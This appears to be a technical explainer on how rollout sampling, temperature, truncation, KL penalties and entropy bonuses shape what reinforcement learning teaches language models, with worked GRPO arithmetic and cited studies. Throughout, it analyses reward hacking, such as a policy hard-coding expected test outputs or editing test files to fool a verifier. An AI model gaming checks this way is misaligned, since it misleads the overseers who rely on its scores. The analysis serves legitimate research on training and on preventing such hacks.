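# Rollout exploration and sampling temperature: how what a policy samples limits what reward can teach it

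## How reward reaches a policy through its own samples

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a scoring procedure rates the answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rated answers more likely. Nobody supplies an answer to copy, so training can reward only what the model produces. Exploration means sampling answers other than those the model already favours. The simplest control over it is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. Sampling determines which correct solutions training can strengthen, and also which ways of cheating it can strengthen, because the update depends on the score and not on how the model earned it.

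A language model responds to a prompt, such as a maths question, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy, and a complete response sampled from it during training is called a rollout. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relates these terms to the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which the prompt plus the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A robot may learn something new because its surroundings vary, for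 example when the floor is slippery, but a language model answering a maths question has no such outside randomness to learn from, except for a little if it runs code or searches the web.

A verifier is the program or model that scores a rollout, and the score is the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. The verifiers used rules to compare maths answers with known solutions, and a compiler and test cases to check code.

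Every such check tests for less than its designers want. A program that just prints the tests' expected outputs will pass them without solving the problem. The score used in training is a proxy reward, and the true reward is the score the designers would give if they could check everything. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without doing the intended task. Yang and colleagues give the classic case of a boat-racing game whose agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, kept picking up the same items, and never finished the race. DeepSeek kept neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict a score, out of its reasoning training because it had observed policies hacking them. It did use one for general questions in a later stage of 1,700 steps, but only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on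 the model may lead to hacking.

### The policy gradient

The dependence on sampling follows from the mathematics of the update. Let x be a prompt, y a response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the policy, R(y) its reward and θ the model's parameters. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^51 responses of just ten tokens, so nobody can compute it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out. Differentiating the sum gives Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y|x), which is no easier. But the derivative of a logarithm supplies the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting it puts the probability back in front of each term:

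∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x)

This is now an average over responses weighted by how often the policy produces them, and sampling can estimate such an average. One refinement reduces the noise. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b times the gradient of Σ_y π(y|x), and that sum always equals 1. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, A. With N rollouts y₁ to y_N the estimate is

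∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Each term pushes the parameters to make one sampled response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The push grows with the magnitude of the advantage. The true average in the earlier formula covers every possible response, but the estimate includes only those the policy sampled. A solution that would have scored 1 therefore contributes nothing to the estimate if the policy never sampled it.

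None of this is specific to language models. Williams published the rule as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and proved that its average update never points away from higher expected reward. He described search as "always a necessary component" of reinforcement learning, and in his algorithms the search came from the learner's own randomness.

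A rare response gets a weak learning signal even without sampling noise. If the policy is a simple softmax over whole responses (a function that turns scores into probabilities), the exact gradient on the score of response y is π(y)(R(y) − J), where R(y) is the response's reward and J is the policy's expected reward. If only one response to a prompt is rewarded, with a reward of 1, its gradient is 0.25 when its probability is one half and about 0.001 when its probability is 1 in 1,000, a difference of about 250 times. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) similarly observes that the expected reinforcement of a single token on successful responses is proportional to its current probability.

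### One step with eight rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used version of this update, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. Earlier methods trained a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward. It then divides by the spread of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

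Suppose the policy draws eight rollouts for one maths problem and the verifier accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful response, including any false starts, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the seven failures. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move these probabilities.

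| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some implementations divide by one less than the group size, which gives the lone success +2.47.

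Under the first convention, a lone success in a group of G rollouts receives an advantage of √(G−1), which is 3.87 for 16 rollouts and 7.94 for 64. GRPO therefore gives a rare success a large advantage when it appears, whether the rollout solved the problem or fooled the verifier. A hack receives a smaller advantage when honest attempts in the same group also succeed, because they raise the group's average reward.

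When all eight rewards are equal, they all equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has this outcome with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and over 99% at p = 0.001. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) measured how common such groups are on a pool of 37,970 maths prompts. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got all eight tries right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the prompts, so about half of the rollouts from uniform sampling would teach it nothing. When every rollout in a group earns full reward by the same hack, the advantages are also zero, so the reward can't move the policy back towards honest work.

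### Zero probability and low probability

Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will give mixed results and spends its rollouts on them. But as Koyluoglu writes, "No sampler can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0," where p is the policy's chance of solving the prompt. It is not obvious how often p is really zero.

An ordinary language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax divides a positive exponential by a sum of positive exponentials. Exact zeros come from constraints on sampling, such as masks that block tokens that would break a required grammar, or a length cap, which rules out every complete response that exceeds it. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, so no reward could have taught the policy a 40,000-token solution during that time. DeepSeek then doubled the cap to 65,536 tokens, and it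 credits the change with a significant jump in both performance and response length.

Any particular long response is extremely unlikely. A thousand tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of about 10^−46, so the policy will almost certainly never write that exact text twice. But training finds or misses behaviours, such as solving the problem by induction or editing the test file, and many different responses show the same behaviour. A behaviour's propensity is the combined probability of those responses, which is the rate at which the policy produces the behaviour when sampled.

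If a behaviour has a propensity of 1 in 1,000, the chance that 16 rollouts contain it at least once is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. Someone who reads 16 sample answers before training will almost always miss it. But training draws many more samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step, and reached 76,800 rollouts by step 150. That many rollouts would contain the behaviour about 77 times on average. The full run of 10,400 steps drew about 5.3 million rollouts, in which a behaviour with a propensity of one in a million would be expected to appear about five times.

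This arithmetic assumes that the propensity stays fixed and is the same for every prompt, and neither holds in practice. A first reward raises the propensity, which makes the behaviour more likely to appear again. Reinforcing a competing behaviour can lower it before the first appearance. A hack must also be accepted by the verifier to earn reward, so if the verifier accepts it half the time, the 77 appearances yield about 38 rewards. The calculation is best read as an estimate of when a behaviour gets its first chances to be rewarded, not of how much training will strengthen it.

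The same reasoning gives an upper bound on a behaviour's propensity when the behaviour never appears in the samples. If the propensity is p, the chance of missing the behaviour in n independent samples is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so zero sightings in n samples mean the propensity is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation works well once n exceeds 30 or so. Zero sightings in 3,000 samples are therefore still consistent with a propensity of 1 in 1,000, at which the behaviour would appear 77 times in the example above.

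The rule shows that "unsolvable" only loosely describes the zero-success prompts in published work. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) classes some competition maths problems as all-failed after 512 unsuccessful rollouts from a small maths model, but the model's success rate on them could still be as high as 0.6%. Koyluoglu sorts prompts by only eight attempts. The exact bound for so small a sample is 31%, so his zero-success bin may well include some prompts that the policy solves fairly often. His method allows for this by increasing the uncertainty it assigns to any bin it has not sampled recently, which leads it to sample that bin again. He also cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries went from all-equal to mixed rewards during training.

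### How an unsampled response can still move

Training can change the probability of a response the policy has never sampled, because probabilities must add up to 1. If training lifts one response from 20% to 50% by raising its score alone, the total for all other responses falls from 80% to 50%, and an unsampled hack at 0.1% falls to about 0.06%. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) gives the general form for a small step that raises the score of token b and lowers that of token a by the same amount η. The probability of any third token v changes by −η π(v)(π(b) − π(a)), although its own score stays the same. In a real network, the scores of unsampled responses change too, because all responses share the same parameters.

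When a sampled token receives a negative advantage, the probability it loses goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely, which Peng and colleagues call the squeeze effect. Penalising failures therefore does little to make a rare alternative more likely. For example, when a sampled token with a probability of 0.1 is penalised, the direct update raises the score of an alternative with a probability of 0.7 three and a half times as much as the score of one with a probability of 0.2.

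Rewarding successes can actively harm it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, ask how often a group gives a usable signal while missing some rare kind of correct response altogether. With total success probability μ, of which the rare kind makes up τ, the answer for N rollouts is

(1−τ)^N − (μ−τ)^N − (1−μ)^N

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and uses a rare correct method in 1% of rollouts. The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts but misses the rare method is 49% with two rollouts, 92% with eight and 0.6% with 512. Very small groups often give no signal, and very large ones usually include the rare method. Groups of the usual size fall in between, and most of their updates strengthen the common methods at the expense of the rare one. Plyusov and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions,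 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated in a small subset of them. They warn against treating the exact boundaries of this intermediate range as predictions for language models.

An unsampled response can gain or lose probability, sometimes a good deal, but its own reward doesn't affect the change. If a correct proof and a piece of nonsense had the same probability and depended on the shared parameters in the same way, their probabilities would change by the same amount until the policy sampled one of them.

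### What a KL penalty preserves

Many training runs penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the starting policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. The penalty still acts when the rewards in a group are all equal, so prompts that produce such groups mostly keep the policy from changing. In an experiment on 190 problems with uniform results, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

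The best policy under this objective has an exact form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The task is to maximise Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) while the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

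and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes KL-penalized RL as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An option that has zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too.

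Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another shows that their odds are the reference odds times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, that factor is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, and that honest solutions and hacks earn a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy is about 99.5% honest solutions and 0.5% hacks. Both probabilities have grown about fivefold, so an honest solution is still 200 times as likely as a hack.

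That protection requires that the policy can produce the honest solution and that the hack does not score higher. If only the hack earns reward, the same formula raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. If the hack earns 1.1 and the honest solution earns 1, then with β = 0.01 the odds of the hack go from 200 to 1 against to 110 to 1 in favour. DeepSeek used a coefficient ten times smaller still and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each such stage reached its optimum, the exponents would add up and the original model would have less influence after each stage, although equally rewarded responses would keep the same odds relative to each other.

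Without a regularisation penalty, there is no single optimum, and real training may not reach any of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) presents a proof that unregularised training ends with all probability on one correct response. The proof shows only that this is one possible optimum, since any distribution over correct responses scores equally well. Which distribution a run ends with depends on the path training takes, and therefore on what the policy happened to sample early. In a toy problem of Peng and colleagues, six short sequences earned the same reward, and GRPO put nearly all the probability on one of them.

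## How sampling temperature changes which behaviours appear

A behaviour's propensity depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the model's parameters. For each token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score z_i, called a logit. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this gives the model's own probabilities, p_i. Since exp(z_i) is proportional to p_i, exp(z_i/T) is proportional to p_i^(1/T), and the formula becomes

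p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose a policy's next token in a coding task commits it to one of three approaches. At T = 1, it writes a general function with probability 90%, imports a library with probability 9% and hard-codes the expected output with probability 1%. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities become 79.0%, 17.0% and 3.9% at T = 1.5, and 97.8%, 2.1% and 0.05% at T = 0.6. If a training step draws 512 rollouts that all reach this point, hard-coding appears about 20 times per step at T = 1.5, five times at T = 1, and once every three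 or four steps at T = 0.6. An unusual but correct method that also had a 1% probability at T = 1 would appear just as often at each temperature.

### The cost over a long answer

The sampler normally applies the same temperature to every token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and at each position the right token has probability 0.99 and a single wrong alternative has 0.01. At T = 1 the policy completes the solution with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. At T = 1.5 the right token's probability falls to 0.955, and the probability of completing the solution falls to 0.955^200, or about 0.01%.

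These effects conflict when a behaviour begins with a rare choice and then needs an exact sequence of tokens. The table combines the two examples.

| Temperature | The 1% choice | 200 exact tokens | The 1% choice, then 10 exact tokens | The 1% choice, then 200 exact tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 91% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 0.34% | 53% | 0.33% | 0.18% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 13% | 0.90% | 0.13% |
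| 1.2 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 | 3.9% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.0004% |

The short behaviour becomes steadily more common as the temperature rises to 1.5. The long one is most common a little below 1 and is about 300 times rarer at 1.5 than at 1. A higher temperature therefore favours rare behaviours that take few tokens. Hard-coding an output may take a dozen tokens and an unusual proof several hundred, so raising the temperature would make the policy more likely to find the hack but less likely to find the proof. A single unlikely token does less harm in real text than in this example, because many tokens have acceptable alternatives and a reasoning model can correct a slip. Still, temperature only adds randomness token by token, and Yang and colleagues note in their survey that it does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration.

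### Truncation

High temperatures are even riskier with a real vocabulary. If 100,000 nonsense tokens equally share 0.1% of the probability at T = 1, their total share rises to about 2% at T = 1.2 and about 32% at T = 1.5. Many samplers therefore cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

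Truncated sampling can remove a behaviour entirely. In the coding example, the general function and the library together hold 99% of the probability, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps those two and never draws the hard-coding token. If the software applies temperature before the cut, raising the temperature to 1.5 doesn't bring hard-coding back, because the two likelier options still hold 96%. Hard-coding returns only above a temperature of about 1.65. Below that, its propensity under the sampler is exactly zero, even though the model gives it 1%. If the policy can start a behaviour in several ways, the behaviour survives as long as every token of at least one of them stays inside the cut.

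### When rollouts and updates use different distributions

The policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the policy that the update changes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains how temperature breaks this assumption. Rollouts sampled at any temperature other than 1 come from the temperature-scaled distribution p(T), so an update that uses the probabilities at T = 1 averages over the wrong distribution.

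One remedy is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature in the update as well. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose temperature varied from token to token. Training was more stable and performance was better when the update used the rollout temperatures than when it used a fixed one. Another remedy is to multiply each token's update by an importance weight, p_i/p_i(T), which corrects for how often the sampler draws the token. The hard-coding token's weight is about 0.25 at T = 1.5 and about 18 at T = 0.6. Large weights make the gradient noisy, so implementations often cap them.

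Reweighting samples cannot make up for tokens that truncation keeps the sampler from ever drawing. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to deal with truncation. The trainer can apply the same cut when it computes the policy's probabilities, or the sampler can leave truncation off, as it did in the paper's experiments.

Without such a fix, truncation also moves the policy in a direction unrelated to reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless when rollouts come from the policy itself, but not when they come from a different distribution μ. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that adding a constant c to every advantage then changes the logits on average by ηc(μ − π), where η is the step size and π is the policy's own distribution. With top-p at 0.95, the coding example has μ = (0.909, 0.091, 0) and π = (0.90,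 0.09, 0.01), so the hard-coding logit changes by an average of −0.01ηc per update. A positive c therefore makes hard-coding less likely and a negative c makes it more likely, even though no rollout contained it.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but a loss that weights every token equally gives long responses more weight, and long responses fail more often, which leaves a net negative shift. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95, and about 30% of responses hit the length limit. Entropy rose when they counted those responses as failures and fell when they left them out of the loss. With untruncated sampling at T = 1, the two treatments gave indistinguishable results. Token-level importance weights removed only 2% of the drift. On a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, two corrections raised held-out accuracy by 8.2 and 8.8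 points over the uncorrected version after ten steps, but neither made a difference with untruncated sampling.

Those gains are larger than most of the differences between temperatures in the training studies below. The drift also reverses direction at temperatures above 1. Comparing temperatures can therefore mix changes in what the policy samples with changes in how the update drifts, unless the update uses the rollout temperature.

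### Entropy collapse and entropy bonuses

The entropy of a next-token distribution is H = −Σ p_i log p_i. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the coding example has an entropy of 0.11 at T = 0.6, 0.36 at T = 1 and 0.61 at T = 1.5. Training logs usually show the average entropy over all tokens in the rollouts. Entropy collapse is a premature fall in this average during training, after which the policy samples few alternatives and its accuracy often stops improving.

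An update that changes the logits by Δz changes the entropy by approximately −Cov(log π, Δz), the negative covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits. Entropy falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, as happens when a policy is rewarded for its usual successes. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) checked the formula on successive checkpoints of 11 training runs and found that it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases.

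Training can settle on one answer even when several earn the same reward, as it did in the toy problem of Peng and colleagues. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each next step and mostly takes the step with the highest estimate. Q-learning settled on one of four equally rewarded three-letter strings. The paper's own method draws each letter at random, with better odds for letters that more often lead to reward under random play, and it found all four.

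A fixed temperature also adds less exploration as the policy's distribution collapses. Suppose training has sharpened the probabilities in the coding example to 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, with hard-coding the least likely. Sampling at T = 1.5 now gives hard-coding a probability of about 1%, the same as it had at T = 1 before training.

An entropy bonus counters collapse by adding λH to the training objective, where λ sets its strength. The derivative of H with respect to a token's logit is −p_i(log p_i + H), which is positive for every token whose probability is below e^(−H). In the original coding example that threshold is 0.70, so the bonus lowers the logit of the general function (derivative −0.227) and raises those of the library (+0.185) and hard-coding (+0.042). Unlike temperature, which changes only which rollouts the sampler draws, the bonus changes the policy itself. It can raise the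 logit of a token that no rollout contained, whether that token leads to a proof, a hack or nonsense.

If an entropy bonus is applied to whole responses and training reaches the optimum, the resulting policy is π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)/λ). This is the KL-penalised optimum with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. A KL penalty preserves the starting odds between equally rewarded responses, whereas an entropy bonus alone would make them equally likely. Real runs stay far from that optimum because they use small coefficients and token-level entropy.

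*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus at two strengths while training the open model Qwen3-14B on maths. GRPO without the bonus averaged 67.0% on six benchmarks. The average was 67.8% with a bonus coefficient of 0.0001 and 66.7% with 0.001, so the benefit was small and disappeared at the higher strength. These maths scores don't show whether a bonus helps an agent that has settled on a hack, which a gridworld experiment described later tests.

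### Training at a fixed temperature

Most studies of training temperature measure performance on maths, code or agent tasks. None of those described here counts reward hacks, so they don't show whether a temperature that improves performance makes hacking more or less common.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA ran one of the clearer comparisons of training temperatures. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions and trained it further on maths with GRPO at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. They used no KL penalty and made one update per batch of rollouts. They then tested every model at a temperature of 0.6 on AIME, an American maths competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

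| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The entropies are temperature-adjusted, meaning they are calculated after the logits are divided by T. Based on several trials, Liu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of choosing the temperature that keeps this adjusted entropy around 0.3. The rule usefully adapts to the model, since a sharper starting policy needs a higher temperature to reach the same entropy.

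The hottest run started with the most entropy but ended with much less than the run at 0.85, so a high temperature at the start does not guarantee more exploration later. Liu and colleagues suspect that the hottest run's lower early rewards, about 3–4% below those at 0.85, led the policy to fall back on safe choices. The evidence for 0.85 over 1.0 is modest. The two runs are level on AIME 2025, and 0.85 leads by 2.3 points on AIME 2024. Test sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which does not include variation between training runs.

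Other models do best at higher temperatures. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or imitate long solutions. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose with temperature for both. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 27.7% after training at 0.6, 28.9% at 1.0 and 29.4% at 1.2, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6% at the same temperatures. But when Zhuang and colleagues tested a range of single temperatures on a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, training converged satisfactorily only below 1.4. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 gained only 0.5 points on the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points on a 32-billion-parameter one.

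### Varying the temperature

A fixed temperature spends as much randomness on arithmetic as on the choice of method. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, instead start each response hot and cool it as the response gets longer. Early tokens tend to set the approach and later ones fill in the details. The temperature of token t is

τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min)

with τ_max = 1.2, and d sets how slowly the response cools. They start d at 25 and add 5 at every training step because responses grow longer during training. By this formula, the temperature reaches a floor of 0.1 after about 19 tokens at the first step and after about 390 tokens at step 100. The floor was 0.1 for models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model tended to write plausible but wrong solutions at such low temperatures, so they gave it a floor of 0.8.

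Compared with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, annealing raised pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. The gain shrank over training, but capped importance weights helped sustain it. Zhou and colleagues also tried the method, with a floor of 0.1, on their two base models. Average accuracy was practically the same as with a fixed temperature of 1.2 (29.41% against 29.36% for one model, and 39.66% against 39.60% for the other).

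Another approach samples the rollouts for each prompt at several temperatures. Zhuang and colleagues used 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 together, and the mixture overtook the best single temperature at step 95. They then combined 1.0 with four temperatures that were too high to train on alone. When those four were between 1.8 and 2.1, the mixture matched the best single temperature. When they were between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy fell only from 0.56 to 0.51. A few rollouts at a sensible temperature seem to be enough to prevent training from failing, though these results come only from 1.5-billion-parameter models.

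Lin and colleagues' method, TGRL, uses the contrast between temperatures as a training signal. For each prompt it draws one rollout at temperature 0.3 (cold) and three at 1.2 (hot), computes advantages over all four, and updates the policy only on the hot ones. If all three hot rollouts succeed, their rewards are equal, so on their own they would give no training signal. If the cold rollout failed, however, the group average is 0.75 and each hot rollout gets an advantage of +0.58. If the cold one also succeeded, every advantage is zero. The policy thus learns most when the hot rollouts do better than the cold one, although a single cold rollout is a noisy measure of how well the policy does at low temperature. TGRL also gives more weight to the tokens whose distribution changes most between the two temperatures.

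Plain GRPO with all four rollouts at temperature 1.2 averaged 67.0% on maths with the 14-billion-parameter model and 66.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one. Mixing the temperatures raised these averages to 68.2% and 67.8%, and also weighting the tokens raised them to 69.4% and 70.2%. GRPO reinforces any behaviour that passes the verifier, so if the hot rollouts pass by hard-coding the output while the cold one makes an honest attempt and fails, the hard-coding gets the +0.58 advantage.

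The temperature can also be learned during training. Every rollout has a temperature at which the model would have been most likely to produce it. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAMPO, a method that shifts future sampling towards the temperatures most likely to produce high-scoring rollouts and away from those most likely to produce low-scoring ones. It requires no extra rollouts. Zhou and colleagues train a small network that takes the model's internal state at each token and determines whether to change the temperature, within a range of 0.6 to 1.5.

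Their network reached 30.5% and 40.9% on the two base models, 1.1 and 1.3 points higher than with a fixed temperature of 1.2. It set higher temperatures for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. Its average temperature rose early in training, fell, and rose again towards the end, which no simple cooling schedule would produce. In the same comparison, TAMPO reached 28.3% and 38.8%, below the scores for the fixed temperature of 1.2, although it beat plain GRPO by one point in Lin and colleagues' tests. Both methods learn from the proxy reward, so they will favour temperatures at which hacks are common if hacks score well.

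### What total entropy leaves out

Many of these methods treat entropy as a measure of useful exploration, but Yu and colleagues found that ranking six variants of GRPO-style training by entropy did not rank them by accuracy. They used each variant to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and top-p at 0.95. The variants produced very different entropy curves. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training and still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test, with the larger model, compared with 71.8% for plain GRPO. KL-Cov kept more of its entropy and had the best average accuracy of the six at 7 billion parameters but the second-worst at 3 billion.

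This is partly because average entropy mixes successful and failed answers. Yu and colleagues found that, on the same questions, failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, and the difference was clear in ten. Average entropy can therefore fall because a policy makes fewer errors, or stay high because it keeps making them. Entropy within the successful answers is ambiguous too, since it rises when a policy words the same method in more ways.

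They therefore also counted distinct strategies among correct answers, after a judge model had removed answers that passed the verifier with invalid reasoning. Every trained model whose results they could report had lost some variety, with between 84% and 99.9% of the starting policy's effective number of strategies remaining. GTPO kept the least at both sizes. It also had the lowest pass@64, at 89.6% for the larger model against 94.8% before training, so its near-zero entropy did reduce its breadth somewhat, which the single-answer score did not show. They ran each variant only once and used one model family, so the rankings could change on a repeat. The link between the number of strategies and pass@64 is based on only five or six models at each size.

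## Reasoning problems the starting model rarely or never solves

Reinforcement learning raises a model's scores on maths and code, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Some think training teaches the model new ways to reason. Others think it mostly increases the frequency of solutions the starting model could already produce, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward.

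### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Accuracy on a single answer can't settle the dispute, since both views predict that it will rise. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes the verifier. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. An estimate from only k samples is noisy. Evaluators usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and work out how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one:

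pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three correct answers in 256 samples give a pass@1 of 1.2% and a pass@64 of 58%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a starting policy has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and training turns it into a policy that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%. But with 18 attempts per problem, the starting policy solves slightly more problems than the trained one, and with 256 it solves practically all of them.

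In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models on maths, programming and visual reasoning, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

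They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, with eight rollouts per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives its scores as percentages.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
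| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, by which point pass@256 had barely fallen. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and lowered test pass@256 by 4.4 points.

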